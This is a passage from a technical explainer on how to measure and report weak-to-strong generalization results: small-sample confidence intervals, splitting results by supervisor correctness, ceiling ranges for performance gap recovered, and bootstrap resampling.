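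The model's errors are a much smaller sample than the full test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual normal approximation fails with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons. The probe corrects 52 of the model's 82 errors, and the Wilson interval for that rate, which is designed for small samples, runs from about 53% to 73%. At the lower end, the probe would do only slightly better than chance on the questions the model gets wrong.

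A study of oversight should also split the table by whether the supervisor was right. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 70%, the student might have corrected 10 of the supervisor's errors in every 100 questions and kept all its correct answers, or corrected 25 and lost 15. PGR is the same in both cases. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, separately for the supervisors' right and wrong answers, and found that larger students copied fewer of the errors. The questions of most interest are those that the supervisor and student both get wrong but the probe gets right, because the student may have held a correct answer that the supervision failed to elicit.

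For the last step, the reported range should run from the lowest credible ceiling to the highest, with the number of labels and the training method stated for each. In the opening example, the student falls 2 to 12 points short of the ceiling, and its PGR is between 0.45 and 0.83. If training a few parameters reached 80%, that would be a reason to take the upper part of the range seriously, because such a small update could have taught the model only a little. If it reached only 72%, the higher ceilings might include new learning, or eliciting the knowledge might take a larger update.

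Each ceiling also has sampling error, which affects PGR more when the ceiling's accuracy is close to the supervisor's. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) measured a weak model and a strong ceiling on two versions of a mathematics test. The weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling 19.6% on 500 questions, compared with 9.34% and 20.12% on 5,000. The paper considers the smaller test representative, but a student that scored 15% on both would have a PGR of 0.44 on the smaller test and 0.53 on the larger. To get an interval for PGR, the experimenter can resample the test questions with replacement many times, recomputing all three accuracies and PGR each time. The report should give this interval for every ceiling in the range.
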